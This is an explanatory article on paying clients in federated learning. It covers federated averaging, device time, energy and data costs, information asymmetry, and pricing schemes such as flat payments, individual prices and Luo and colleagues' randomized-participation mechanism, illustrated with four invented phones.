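# Incentive mechanisms for federated learning when clients differ in compute, memory, bandwidth and battery

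## Federated learning and the need to pay participants

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays on many separate devices or inside many separate organisations. A central computer sends out the current model, each participant improves its copy on its own data, and only the improved copy comes back. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the name and the standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because what people type and photograph is useful for training but also private. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google has since used federated learning to train next-word prediction and emoji suggestions. Apple has used it for speech recognition in Siri, and other groups have built systems for hospitals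 and banks.

In a data centre, whoever wants the model pays for the computers. In federated learning, participants bear part of that expense because they use their own processor time, memory, mobile data and battery charge to train a model that may belong to somebody else. An incentive mechanism is the set of rules by which the organiser chooses and rewards participants. The reward can be money, but *A Comprehensive Survey of Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* (Zeng, Zeng et al., 2021) also includes business reputation and a share in the finished model.

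### One round of training

A client is any device or organisation that trains the shared model on its own data. The server organises the training, combines the results and, where anybody gets paid, pays the clients. One cycle of work is a round. In the standard algorithm, federated averaging, it goes like this:

1. The server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current model, which is a long list of numbers called parameters.
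2. Each of these clients goes through its own examples a set number of times, in small batches, and adjusts the parameters after each batch to reduce the model's errors.
3. Each client uploads its adjusted parameters.
4. The server averages them, giving more weight to clients with more data, and the result is the starting model for the next round.

If client k holds n_k of the n examples in the round, its version of the model has weight n_k/n in the average. For example, if one client with 300 examples moves a parameter to 0.8 and another with 100 examples moves it to 0.4, the new value is ¾ × 0.8 + ¼ × 0.4 = 0.7.

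McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit recognisers on separate sets of 600 images and averaged their parameters. The averaged model was bad when the two had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it did better on the full training set than either original model. Federated averaging therefore gives every client in a round the same starting model. The same experiments showed that letting clients do more work between uploads cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100, compared with uploading after a single step. This greatly reduces communication but requires more computation on the clients.

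The rounds are synchronous, so the server waits for the uploads before it averages them. In *An Incentive Mechanism for Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, Tang and Wong therefore define the length of a round as the longest total time any client takes to download, compute and upload. If nine clients need one minute and the tenth needs five, the round lasts five minutes, and an hour holds twelve rounds instead of sixty. A slow client that holds up a round is called a straggler.

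Large systems do not wait indefinitely for slow clients. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's production system, where a typical round needed a few hundred phones. Between 6% and 10% of phones dropped out during a round, so the server usually selected 130% of the number it needed and ignored updates that arrived too late. One next-word model took 3,000 rounds over five days, at two to three minutes a round. This method keeps training moving, but a phone whose update arrives late has already used the electricity and data, and phones on the slowest connections will have their updates ignored most often.

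### Phones and organisations

Who pays the participants in federated learning depends on who owns the model. In cross-device projects, a company owns the model, and phones, sensors or other small machines train it. Zeng and colleagues put the number of clients in these projects between a hundred and ten billion. In cross-silo projects, fewer than a hundred hospitals, banks or companies train a model that all of them will use, and the server is a third party that only coordinates the training. Device owners can therefore seek payment from the company, while organisations in a cross-silo project can seek it only from each other.

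Tang and Wong treat the computing and communication resources that organisations put into such a project as a public good, like a radio broadcast. The others cannot stop an organisation that did no training from using the finished model, and its use takes nothing away from theirs. Each organisation therefore has a reason to free-ride, which means taking the benefit and leaving the work to the rest. In the plainest version, which Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya (2025), in *Incentive-Based Federated Learning*, describe, a participant simply sends back the model it has just received. (Detecting this is a separate technical problem.)

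Tang and Wong's remedy is a system of side payments. Each organisation names the number of rounds it wants and a price per round. The server runs the average of the requested numbers. Each organisation's payment depends on the difference between the prices named by two other organisations, so it can't raise its own receipts by naming a different price. The payments add up to zero, so the scheme needs no outside money. In a simulation with ten organisations, the five that valued an accurate model at $16 per unit of improvement paid the five that valued it at $4. When all ten valued it equally, no organisation paid another.

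They also prove that, in equilibrium, no organisation is worse off taking part than it would be if no training happened at all. The proof does not cover the case where an organisation could stay out and still use the model, which would be better for it than no training.

### Why it matters who takes part

The server usually can't just use the cheapest and fastest clients, because clients don't hold random samples of the same data. One person's phone holds that person's messages and photographs, which do not represent the whole population. Such data is called non-identical, or "non-IID" (not independent and identically distributed). Clients also hold different amounts of data, because some people use an application far more than others.

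Federated averaging is designed to minimise the average error over participating clients' examples. Suppose phones on mobile data hold a fifth of all examples, mostly written in one dialect. If those phones never take part, their examples have no weight in training, and further rounds with the other phones will not make up for the missing dialect.

*Energy-Aware Deep Learning on Resource-Constrained Hardware* (2025), a survey that covers devices with irregular power, reports that choosing clients by available energy can bias the model towards devices that have energy more often and make it worse overall. *Mayfly* (Bian, Cheu and colleagues, 2024), which describes a Google system that computes statistics on phones, reports that phones that respond quickly tend to be more capable and better connected, which is associated with higher socioeconomic status. Bonawitz and colleagues, however, had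 not seen bias cause problems in practice. They relied on live comparison tests of each finished model to catch it, and added that whether it causes problems probably depends on the application and the population. Such tests can miss harm to a small group if they measure only averages over all users.

Zeng and colleagues stress that a few good participants can outperform many slow ones with poor data, so adding clients does not always help. A slow client with data that no other client has is the difficult case for designing a reward scheme.

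### When the server need not pay

Some clients will train a model unpaid because they want to use it. Zeng and colleagues give the example of Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, where people contribute to get a better product. This motive only partly explains their participation, because one phone among millions barely changes the model and its owner will receive the improved keyboard anyway. Phone owners participate unpaid mainly because it burdens them so little.

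Google's eligibility rules limit the burden on phone owners. In the system that Bonawitz and colleagues describe, the training software runs only when the phone is idle, charging and on an unmetered network such as Wi-Fi, and it stops as soon as one of these conditions fails. Training therefore uses power from the charger and data with no per-megabyte charge, and it runs when nobody is using the phone. Google's help page *Learn how Gboard gets better* lists the same three conditions and says that federated learning is on by default and that users can turn it off.

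These rules exclude many phones. Bonawitz and colleagues noted that in some countries most people rarely have an unmetered connection, and their system also required at least 2 GB of memory. *Cumulative Utility Parity for Fair Federated Learning under Intermittent Client Participation* (2026) uses a record of 1,000 real phones, of which 213 were charging and on Wi-Fi less than 5% of the time. Bian and colleagues measured the effect of the rules directly. Their early system got results from 49.4% of phones in a week when it enforced all three conditions, and from 76.4% when it required only that the phone be idle. In India the share rose from 19.8% to 63.9%. Their tasks were far lighter than model training, so these figures show how many more phones can be reached, but not how many owners would accept training on battery power.

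By 2026 Google had a new system, from Daly and colleagues, in which phones encrypt and upload their training data and servers do the training. The training runs inside trusted execution environments, hardware that keeps the data hidden even from the people who run the servers. A phone still counts as available only when it is on Wi-Fi, plugged in and has enough battery, but it has much less to do. For a Japanese keyboard model, the old system used 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones in 38 days. The new one collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them.

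In the old system, 27 million available phones contributed nothing. Of these, 20.5 million had never received a task from the server, so payment would not have recruited them. The other 6.5 million had received at least one task but never finished one. An organiser with low participation should check whether available clients are receiving tasks before setting up a reward scheme. Moving the work to sealed servers may also be cheaper than paying clients to do it, provided that they accept uploading their data in encrypted form. So far Google has used the new system for small models, of up to 10 million parameters.

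### When payment is needed

Clients need to be paid when joining is a real burden and gains them little from the model. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya list several deterrents: the computing and communication required, some remaining privacy risk, and benefits that are delayed, uncertain and shared by everyone. Sometimes training cannot wait until phones are charging overnight. *FLeet* (2020) gives the example of a news recommender, where one reader's clicks are useful to another reader now but worthless by the time the first reader's phone is back on Wi-Fi and charging. In other projects, the phones with the missing data seldom meet those conditions.

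The cost of taking part in a round of training can vary widely, as four hypothetical devices show. Device A is a new phone that is charging and on Wi-Fi, and a round costs its owner 1 cent. B is on Wi-Fi but running on battery, so a round costs its owner 2 cents. C is running on battery and using mobile data, which raises the cost to 4 cents. D is an old phone with a low battery and a slow mobile connection, and its owner's cost is 8 cents. Google's rules would admit only A. A server that needs data from the others has to compensate their owners, and economists have a few terms for judging how well it does so.

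| Term | Meaning | Example with the invented devices |
|---|---|---|
| Participation condition (individual rationality) | No client loses by joining | An offer of 5 cents a round meets it for C (cost 4) but not for D (cost 8) |
| Surplus | A client's payment minus its true cost | At 5 cents, C's surplus is 1 cent and A's is 4 |
| Social cost | The total real cost to clients and server, with payments between them cancelled out | A and B work for 5 cents each: the server pays 10, but the clients' real cost is 3, plus any cost of the server's own |
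| Information rent | The payment above cost that a client earns because the server cannot see its cost | The server offers everyone 4 cents to be sure of getting C, and B, which would have worked for 2, keeps 2 |
| Truthfulness (incentive compatibility) | No client gains by misreporting its type | The server pays 5 cents to any device reporting a cost of 5 or less: B earns 3 whether it reports 2 or 4, and nothing if it reports 6 |

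A client's type, in the last row, is the set of private facts that decide which offers it will accept, such as its cost or its upload time. A client's surplus is information rent only if the server pays it because it lacks the client's private information. If the server knew B's cost and paid 4 cents anyway, B would get a surplus but no information rent.

### Why the server cannot simply ask

The server can record when an update arrives, but not what the device's owner pays for mobile data or how much a flat battery at six in the evening would matter to them. *Incentive Mechanisms for Federated Learning* (Tu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives this information asymmetry as one of the main reasons for designing incentives. It also describes self-reporting, in which clients state what they contribute, as the most straightforward way to measure contributions, but clients can easily lie in these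 reports.

Suppose the server asks each device for its cost and pays the amount reported. Owners who report honestly earn no surplus. If C reports 7 cents and the server still hires it, its owner gains 3 cents a round by overstating the cost. Only the risk of losing the work to a cheaper device deters owners from exaggerating, and that risk is lowest for clients with data the server cannot get elsewhere.

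Overpayment by itself only moves money from the server to the clients, but exaggerated asking prices can also lead the server to choose a device that costs more to run. Suppose the server needs one device and takes the lowest price. A round costs device A 1 cent and device B 2 cents. A's owner guesses that the others are expensive and asks for 4 cents, while B's owner asks for 3. The server chooses B, so the round uses 2 cents of resources instead of 1.

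## Measuring what a training round costs each device

Most incentive schemes calculate a client's costs with the same set of formulas for the time and energy a round takes. *Incentive Design for Efficient Federated Learning in Mobile Networks* (Kang, Xiong and colleagues, 2019) used them in an early contract scheme, and *Pinching Antennas-Assisted Low-Latency Federated Learning Over Multi-User Wireless Networks* (2026) still uses the same two energy formulas.

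### Time and energy in the standard model

A processor works in cycles, and its frequency is the number of cycles it completes per second. For one pass through a client's data, the formulas are:

- Computing time = c × s / f
- Computing energy = ζ × c × s × f²
- Upload rate: r = B × log₂(1 + ρh/N₀)
- Upload time = σ / r
- Upload energy = ρ × upload time

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
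| c | Processor cycles needed for one training example | 20 million |
| s | Number of examples | 500 |
| f | Processor frequency | 2.91 GHz (2.91 billion cycles per second) |
| ζ | Chip constant, also called effective capacitance | 1.3 × 10⁻²⁸ watts per cubic hertz |
| σ | Size of the update | 40 megabits (5 megabytes) |
| B | Bandwidth, the width of the radio channel | 1 MHz |
| ρ | Transmit power | 0.2 watts |
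| h | Channel gain, the share of the transmitted power that reaches the receiver | Enters only through ρh/N₀ |
| N₀ | Background noise | Enters only through ρh/N₀ |
| ρh/N₀ | Signal-to-noise ratio | 15 |

The frequency and the chip constant in this example follow from measurements of a Google Pixel 8 Pro in *A Methodology to Assess Power Modeling in Energy-Aware Federated Learning* (2026). The other values are invented. (Kang and colleagues write the rate with a natural logarithm; base 2 gives it in bits per second.)

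If the phone makes five passes through its 500 examples, it needs 5 × 500 × 20 million = 50 billion cycles. At 2.91 billion cycles per second, computing takes 17 seconds and uses 1.3 × 10⁻²⁸ × 50 billion × (2.91 billion)² = 55 joules. The upload rate is 1 million × log₂(16) = 4 megabits per second, so sending the update takes 10 seconds and uses 0.2 × 10 = 2 joules. The round takes 27 seconds and uses 57 joules, not counting the download, which Kang and colleagues ignore because downloads are usually much faster than uploads.

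An upload takes longer and uses more energy when the signal is poor. If the signal-to-noise ratio falls from 15 to 1, the rate drops to 1 megabit per second, and the same update takes 40 seconds and 8 joules. The formula understates the battery drain of an upload because ρ includes only the power that leaves the antenna, not the additional power that the radio's electronics use.

In the model, doubling the chip's frequency halves the computing time and quadruples the computing energy. Energy use rises because a chip needs a higher supply voltage to run faster, and the energy used per cycle is proportional to the square of that voltage. If voltage rose in exact proportion to frequency, energy per cycle would rise with the square of frequency.

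On real phones, voltage rises more slowly than frequency. The fastest core of the Pixel 8 Pro runs at 0.5 to 2.91 GHz, a factor of 5.8, while its voltage rises only from 0.53 to 1.20 volts. Over that range its measured power rose from 0.10 to 3.18 watts, so energy per cycle rose about 5.5 times, compared with the 34 times predicted by the formula. At 0.5 GHz the example job would take 100 seconds and use 10 joules based on the measured power, compared with 1.6 joules based on the formula.

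*A Methodology to Assess Power Modeling in Energy-Aware Federated Learning* also tested the formula with one chip constant per group of cores, averaged over the lowest and highest speeds. At top speed, it overestimated power by 262% on the Pixel's fastest core and by 959% on its small, efficient cores. A formula that used the actual voltage stayed within 5%. Phones do not normally report that voltage, so the researchers had to find it by monitoring the chip's power supplies while loading each group of cores in turn. This step is needed only once for each type of chip. The tests used a stress program at a steady 30 °C, but long training runs get hotter.

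The error matters for incentives because some schemes, including that of Kang and colleagues, pay clients for the processor frequency they contribute. A server that overestimates the energy needed at high frequencies will pay too much for fast work. Such schemes are also hard to use on iPhones, where the operating system, not the app, sets the frequency. A server can avoid both problems by paying for updates that arrive by a certain time.

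### What training uses on real phones

Simulations of incentive schemes are often a poor guide to actual resource use. Kang and colleagues set c, the CPU cycles per example, to 5 and s, the number of examples, to 20. A modern phone would finish that work in well under a microsecond. Measurements on phones give a better idea of the scale.

| Phone | Training job | Time | Energy | Electricity at 30 cents per kWh |
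|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 5 | Small image classifier, 500 images, 5 passes | not given | 0.0065 Wh | 0.0002 cents |
| Pixel 7a | Same | not given | 0.0145 Wh | 0.0004 cents |
| Pixel 8a | Same | not given | 0.0195 Wh | 0.0006 cents |
| iPhone 17 Pro | Adapter for a language model with 3 billion parameters, 405 product reviews, 3 passes | 1.74 hours | 7.3 Wh | 0.22 cents |
| iQOO 15 | Adapter for a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, exam questions (MMLU) | 25.9 hours | 21 Wh | 0.63 cents |

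The Pixel figures come from Gao, Tavallaie and Zomaya (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Federated Learning via Carbon-Aware Client Selection*. They reset Android's battery statistics, unplugged each phone, trained the model and read how much charge the training process had used. The newest of the three phones used three times as much energy as the oldest for the same job, so a phone's age is a poor guide to its energy use. Training places little burden on device A in the invented example because the device is charging and on Wi-Fi, not because it is new.

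Language models need far more. In *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026) trained adapters, small sets of extra parameters added to a model that otherwise stays fixed. They used a single iPhone and no server, but a client in federated fine-tuning would do the same kind of local work. The run in the table used 47% of a full charge. A run on 987 reviews drained a full battery just over halfway through.

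Time and energy in these runs depended on the number of tokens (the word pieces that a language model reads), with each token taking about 0.011 seconds and 0.04 joules. The number of reviews was a worse guide. A set of 448 reviews took longer than a set of 550 because its reviews were longer. A server that pays per example would therefore underpay people who write long messages.

Heat also makes training time harder to predict. The iPhone started at 166 tokens per second and settled at 83 to 89, with half of the drop in roughly the first six minutes. Every schedule with pauses for cooling completed less work per hour than continuous training. A server that tests a phone's speed for only one minute could underestimate the time an update takes by half.

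The iQOO 15 figures come from *MobileFineTuner* (Geng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). The software runs only on the phone's main processor and takes its power figures from Android's built-in power profile, so the energy is not directly comparable with the iPhone's. The paper's comparison of two phones on the same job is more useful here. The iQOO 15 took 14.9 seconds for each update of the model's parameters and a Huawei nova 9 Pro took 55.2, so the Huawei would be a straggler in any round that gave both phones the same work.

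These are costs of local training, and a federated project may need many rounds. *Moss* (2025) estimated the total energy each method used by measuring every component of the phone over five rounds and scaling the result to the number of rounds the method needed. Its own method used an average of 7.2 kilojoules for a whole project, or 10.8% of the battery of a Huawei Mate X3. The most demanding of the other methods used 79.6 kilojoules, more than a full charge. The choice of training method can therefore change a client's costs more than the choice of phone.

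### Memory as a threshold

Energy and data use grow with the amount of work, but memory is a hard limit, and payment can't make a device complete training that doesn't fit. Geyko and colleagues found that iOS shuts down any training process that uses more than about 6 GB on the iPhone 17 Pro, although the phone has 12 GB. In their basic set-up, training took 4.7 GB with texts of 256 tokens, and iOS ended it with texts of 512 tokens.

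Changing how the phone trains can help. Geyko and colleagues reached 1,024 tokens, using 4.1 GB, by storing fewer intermediate results and recalculating the rest when needed. At the same text length, this cut training speed by 15% to 23%. Geng and colleagues tested four models on two Huawei phones with 8 GB of memory, and none would train on either phone without at least one memory-saving method. The iQOO 15, with 16 GB, needed none. So a device below the memory threshold cannot take part however much it is paid, and for a device just above it, limited memory often means that training takes more time and energy.

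### From joules to cents

At 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, a round that uses 0.1 Wh costs 0.003 cents in electricity. Even the iPhone run that took nearly half a charge used about a fifth of a cent of electricity. If electricity were the only cost, almost no owners would need to be paid.

Yet many incentive schemes treat energy as the client's only cost. Kang and colleagues subtract μ × energy from the client's reward, where μ is a fixed weight that they set to 1 for simplicity. In *Incentive-Aware Resource Allocation Using Double Auction for Many-to-Many Federated Learning*, Wang and Yen also define a client's payoff as its reward minus its energy cost, though they point out that a battery-powered sensor has very different constraints from a workstation on mains power. The value of a joule to the device's owner depends on the power source and the time. Four other costs usually matter more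 than electricity.

**Mobile data.** If the model and the update are 5 megabytes each, a client transfers 10 megabytes a round. At $2 per gigabyte, this costs 2 cents, thousands of times more than the electricity. Data plans charge for both directions, so a formula for cost should include the download, though a formula for time can reasonably ignore it. Owners with an unused allowance pay nothing extra, while those who have gone over a limit may pay a great deal.

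In *Monetary Assessment of Battery Life on Smartphones*, Hosio, Ferreira and colleagues (2016) measured how much money people want for their battery charge. For a week, they held hourly auctions in which volunteers offered to sell 10% of their battery, and software then drained that much from the lowest bidder's phone. According to the University of Oulu's *How much is your smartphone battery really worth?*, volunteers asked for €2.22 on average, and €4.41 when it was their last 10%. The electricity in 10% of a battery the size of the iPhone 17 Pro's costs about 0.05 cents.

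A joule is worth more to a phone's owner as the battery empties, because spending it on training means giving up more valuable uses. When the phone is at 90% and the owner will plug it in at bedtime, the energy for one round would probably have gone unused. At 5%, the owner might have needed the same energy for a phone call or a map on the way home. Draining a low battery can also make the owner anxious, which is a harm in itself. In *Quantifying Low-Battery Anxiety of Mobile Users*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2020) built a curve of anxiety against battery level from a survey of 2,032 people, most of them young and in China. They also cite a survey by the phone maker LG in which nine out of ten people felt panic at 20% or lower.

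Scaling the auction prices down to a single round probably gives too high a figure. The 57-joule round in the example uses about 0.1% of an iPhone battery, which would come to 2 euro cents at the average price and 4 or 5 cents in the last tenth of the charge, but nobody notices a loss of 0.1%. Scaling the prices this way is more reasonable when a phone takes part in a hundred rounds in a day.

Batteries lose capacity with use. If a replacement costs $80 and lasts for 800 full charges, each full charge wears away 10 cents' worth of battery. The 57-joule round then costs about 0.01 cents in wear and the iPhone run about 5 cents, both around twenty times the price of the electricity.

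**Slowed use.** Training can slow a device while somebody is using it. In *How Much is Performance Worth to Users?*, Hastings, Chilton and Sethumadhavan (2023) offered people real money to have their own computers slowed down for up to several days. On average, people wanted $2.27 a day for a 10% slowdown, $4.07 for 20% and $4.44 for 30%. The 10% figure is about 0.16 cents a minute over 24 hours. The computers ran Windows, so the figures are only a rough guide for phones. Waiting until the device is idle avoids slowing the user down, but Geng and colleagues found that if a phone trains while it charges, the heat slows charging.

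The four invented devices combine these costs as follows, in cents per round:

| Device | Energy and use | Battery | Mobile data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: new phone, charging, Wi-Fi | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B: on battery, Wi-Fi | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C: on battery, mobile data | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| D: old phone, low battery, slow mobile data | 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 |

"Energy and use" covers electricity, wear and any slowing of the phone or its charging. One cent is a high estimate for the 57-joule job and a more realistic one for several minutes of work on a language model. The figure is the same for all four devices to keep the arithmetic simple. "Battery" is the inconvenience of having less charge left, which is zero for A and highest for D. Each round uses 10 megabytes of data, for which C's owner pays $2 per gigabyte and D's owner pays $4 per gigabyte.

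### What the server can find out

The server can count the bytes sent each way and time the upload, and the rest of the round is mostly computing time. However, the server cannot infer from the computing time how much work the client did. Computing time is c × s / f, where c is the number of processor cycles per example, s is the number of examples and f is the processor speed, so 17 seconds could mean 500 examples on a fast processor or 250 on one half as fast. Kang and colleagues therefore list both the amount of data and the available computing power among what the server does not know.

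The server can estimate a phone's energy use if it knows the phone model and somebody has measured that model on a similar job. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026), which measured phones running language models, compares ways to take such measurements. External meters are the most precise, but they bypass the battery and change how the phone heats up. An app on an ordinary Android phone can instead record battery voltage and current every 100 milliseconds. iPhones give apps much less detail. Geyko and colleagues could read the battery level only in steps of 5%, or about 2.8 kilojoules, so the reading would not change until after about fifty rounds of 57 joules each.

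The device can also do the calculation itself. In the system that Gao and colleagues built to reduce carbon emissions, each phone measures its energy use the first time it trains and reuses that figure until the amount of data it holds changes. It multiplies the figure by the carbon intensity of the local electricity supply and sends the server only the result, which keeps its location and charging habits private. A phone could report its cost in cents in the same way. Software on the phone can also report whether it is charging, how full the battery is and whether it is on Wi-Fi, though the server then relies on the software to report accurately.

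The server still has to ask owners what they pay for data and how much they would accept for their battery charge. In *Incentivizing Federated Learning under Long-Term Energy Constraint via Online Randomized Auctions*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues have each device submit an asking price, its number of examples, and the energy it needs for computing and for communication.

The payment people want for a slowdown depends heavily on whether the choice is real. Hastings and colleagues asked a separate group about slowdowns in an online survey, where no computer was slowed and no money was at stake. This group wanted $11.15 a day for a 10% slowdown, about five times as much as people who faced a real choice. A server that set its rewards from a questionnaire could overpay by a similar factor.

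The devices that are most expensive to recruit are also the hardest for the server to assess. A's whole cost comes from energy and use, which the server can estimate roughly from the phone model and the job. But 7 of D's 8 cents depend on its owner's data plan and on how much the owner minds a flat battery.

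## Why paying every client the same amount fails

The simplest reward scheme offers every client the same flat payment per round. Suppose a server can reach 100 clients, 25 like each of the four invented devices, whose costs are 1, 2, 4 and 8 cents a round. Together, the 100 clients' costs come to 375 cents a round. A client joins if the payment at least covers its cost.

| Flat payment (cents) | Who joins | Clients | Server pays | True cost | Information rent |
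|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 2 | A, B | 50 | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| 4 | A, B, C | 75 | 300 | 175 | 125 |
| 8 | A, B, C, D | 100 | 800 | 375 | 425 |

When the server raises a flat payment, it also pays more to clients who had already accepted less. Raising the payment from 4 to 8 cents brings in the 25 D clients and increases the server's total payment by 500 cents. The D clients receive 200 of that, and the other 300 goes to the 75 clients who would have worked for 4 cents. Each D client therefore costs the server an extra 20 cents, although its own cost is 8 cents.

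With a budget of 375 cents, the server could cover every client's true cost exactly, but if it offers everyone the same payment, no D client joins. At 4 cents each, 75 clients join, for a total of 300 cents. If the server splits the remaining 75 cents among them, each gets 5 cents and nobody new joins.

This is not a bad result if we count only the number of clients. Anari, Goel and Nikzad (2014) studied a buyer with a fixed budget and many small sellers whose costs are private in *Mechanism Design for Crowdsourcing*. The buyer starts with a high common rate and lowers it until it can afford everyone who is still willing. This gets at least half the value that a buyer who knew every cost could get, and no truthful scheme can guarantee more than about 63%. But their basic model adds up each seller's value separately, so losing 25 similar sellers is no worse than losing any other 25 of equal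 value. In federated learning, losing all the D clients could remove a whole kind of data.

How much that harms the model has to be tested. In *HeteroSwitch*, Kim, Ghasemi and colleagues (2024) photographed the same pictures with nine types of phone and trained an image classifier on the photos. When each type's share of the training matched its market share, accuracy was 3.2% to 16.9% lower on the seven less common types than on the two most common. Yet when they left one type out of training, accuracy on several older phones rose. Because every phone photographed the same pictures, the experiment measured only the effect of different cameras and image software, not what happens when the missing owners write in another dialect or photograph different things.

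The server could keep some D clients by offering 8 cents each to 46 clients chosen at random, which costs 368 cents. On average it would get 11 or 12 of each type, so the sample would be balanced, but 54 willing clients would have no work.

### A separate price for each client

If the server knows each client's cost, it can offer A clients 1 cent, B clients 2, C clients 4 and D clients 8. All 100 then join, for a total of 375 cents. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (Procaccia, Shao and Shapira, 2025) derives a similar rule for participants who want an accurate model at the least cost to themselves. Each participant receives exactly what its contributed examples cost, and under the paper's assumptions none can gain by misreporting.

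Clients can often choose how much work to do as well as whether to join. Researchers usually model this choice as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and followers respond. The server, as leader, announces prices, and each client then picks the amount of work that suits it best. The best prices can be found by calculating how a client would respond to any price, then choosing the prices that lead to the best responses for the server.

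*Motivating Workers in Federated Learning* (Sarikaya and Ercetin, 2019) models a server that buys processor speed from each device at a price per unit. A device's energy use rises with the square of its speed, so it sells more speed when the price is higher. The server divides a fixed budget among the devices to shorten the round. In the paper's simulations, recruiting more devices at first reduced total training time because more varied data cut the number of rounds needed. Beyond a certain number of devices, the longer wait for the slowest one outweighed this gain.

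### Paying for a share of the rounds

In *Incentive Mechanism Design for Unbiased Federated Learning with Randomized Client Participation*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2023) let each client choose its probability q of joining a given round. The server pays a price P each time the client joins, so the expected payment per round is Pq. The client's expected cost per round is cq², where c is its cost per round if it joins every round.

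The square means that each increase in participation burdens the client more than the last. This is plausible for a phone whose owner first lets it join the rounds that cause no trouble, such as those at night on a charger, and only later the ones that drain the battery during the day.

Clients that join more often would otherwise have too much influence on the model, so the server multiplies each update by 1/q, where q is the client's probability of joining a round. An update from a client with q = ¼ counts four times, which on average makes up for the three rounds in four that the client misses. The expected result of a round is therefore the same as if every client had taken part.

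The correction removes the bias but makes training more erratic, because a client that seldom joins has a very large effect when it does. A client that joins with probability q has a weight of 1/q when it joins and zero otherwise. Its average weight is 1, and the variance is q × (1/q²) − 1 = (1 − q)/q. The variance is 0 for a client that always joins, 1 for one that joins half the time and 9 for one that joins a tenth of the time.

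The same expression appears in Luo and colleagues' limit on the model's error after R rounds:

expected excess error ≤ (1/R) × [α × (sum over clients of a²G²(1 − q)/q) + β]

Here a is the client's share of all examples, and G is an upper limit on the size of the changes computed from its data at each training step. The constants α and β depend on the model and the training settings. The proof assumes that the error has a single lowest point and curves upwards around it, which is true of some simple models but not of neural networks in general. The server chooses prices to minimise this upper limit on the error because it cannot know the actual error before training.

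### How the best prices differ from a flat price

When clients have no interest of their own in the model and their data is equally useful, they differ only in cost. A client's surplus is then Pq − cq², which is largest at q = P/(2c), so the client chooses that value, up to a maximum of 1. Below that maximum, a flat price makes q proportional to 1/c, and a client with eight times the cost joins one-eighth as often.

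The server's expected payment to a client is Pq = 2cq². Because (1 − q)/q equals 1/q − 1, the server should minimize the sum of 1/q within its budget. A slight increase in q lowers 1/q at a rate of 1/q² and raises the expected payment at a rate of 4cq. At the best prices, an extra cent reduces the error by the same amount whichever client receives it, so 1/(4cq³) is the same for all clients. Therefore q is proportional to 1/∛c, and the price 2cq is proportional to c^(2/3).

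A client with eight times another's cost joins half as often, because the cube root of 8 is 2. Its price is 8 × ½ = 4 times as high, so its total payment is 4 × ½ = 2 times as large.

The next table applies this to the 100 invented clients, with c set to their costs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 cents. The server spends 93.75 cents a round under both schemes.

| Client type | Flat price (cents) | Share of rounds joined | (1 − q)/q | Best price (cents) | Share of rounds joined | (1 − q)/q |
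|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | 100% | 0 | 1.13 | 57% | 0.77 |
| B | 2.00 | 50% | 1 | 1.80 | 45% | 1.22 |
| C | 2.00 | 25% | 3 | 2.85 | 36% | 1.80 |
| D | 2.00 | 12.5% | 7 | 4.53 | 28% | 2.53 |

The best prices bring fewer clients into an average round, 41 instead of 47. But for one client of each type, the error terms add up to 6.3 instead of 11. The server pays A and B clients less and uses the savings to get C and D clients to join more often. (Whether it is fair to pay D's owner four times as much as A's for the same round is a separate question.)

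Individual prices do not reduce the clients' total surplus in this case. Under either scheme, each client is paid 2cq² and has a cost of cq², so half of all the money paid is surplus.

These results depend on the shape of the cost curve. A D client joins some rounds for 2 cents only because its first few rounds cost almost nothing in the model. If every round cost it 8 cents, neither 2 cents nor 4.53 cents would recruit it. Luo and colleagues state that their results hold for any exponent above 1, not just for the square. With an exponent of 1.5, the same derivation shows that a client with eight times the cost of another participates only 1/64 as much at a flat price, but 44% as much at the best prices. A flat price therefore does more damage when the cost of each additional round is closer to constant.

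### When clients pay the server

Some clients want the finished model for themselves. Luo and colleagues give each client a number v for how much it values an improvement over the best model it could train alone. The price then becomes:

P = 2cq − v × αa²G²/(Rq²)

The first part is the price that a client with no interest in the model would need. The second is the client's gain from the better model that results when it joins slightly more often. The server can subtract this gain because the client would do some of the work without pay. If v exceeds a threshold, the price is negative and the client pays to take part. In one of the paper's tests with 40 clients, none had a negative price when v was zero, three did when v averaged 4,000, and five did when it averaged 80,000.

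Strangely, a client that values the model more joins less often than an otherwise identical client, because the server offers it a lower price.

Charging clients may be harder in practice than in this analysis. As q approaches zero, (1 − q)/q grows without limit, so each client in the analysis acts as though its own absence would ruin the trained model. A real client among forty could free-ride on the others, so the server must be able to withhold the trained model from clients that do not pay.

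*Mechanism Design for Federated Learning with Non-Monotonic Network Effects* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a mechanism in which clients can help with training, buy the finished model or do without it. The buyers' payments fund rewards for those who train. In tests on a hardware prototype, the mechanism cut the additional money needed for rewards by up to 93% compared with existing schemes. It suits an owner like D's, who might rather buy the model than train it, but if the owner buys it, the model learns nothing from that owner's data.

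### A test on 40 small computers

Luo and colleagues tested their prices on 40 Raspberry Pis, cheap single-board computers, with a laptop as the server. They compared their own individual prices with prices proportional to each client's amount of data and with a flat price, using the same budget for all three. The devices trained simple classifiers on artificial data, handwritten digits (MNIST) and handwritten letters (EMNIST). Each device held a different amount of data, and in the digit test each held only one to six of the ten digits. The times below are the seconds each scheme took to reach a target accuracy, averaged over 20 runs.

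| Data | Individual prices | Prices by amount of data | Flat price | Time saved compared with flat price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 668 | 759 | 871 | 23% |
| Digits | 411 | 1,096 | 1,767 | 77% |
| Letters | 1,412 | 1,766 | 2,645 | 47% |

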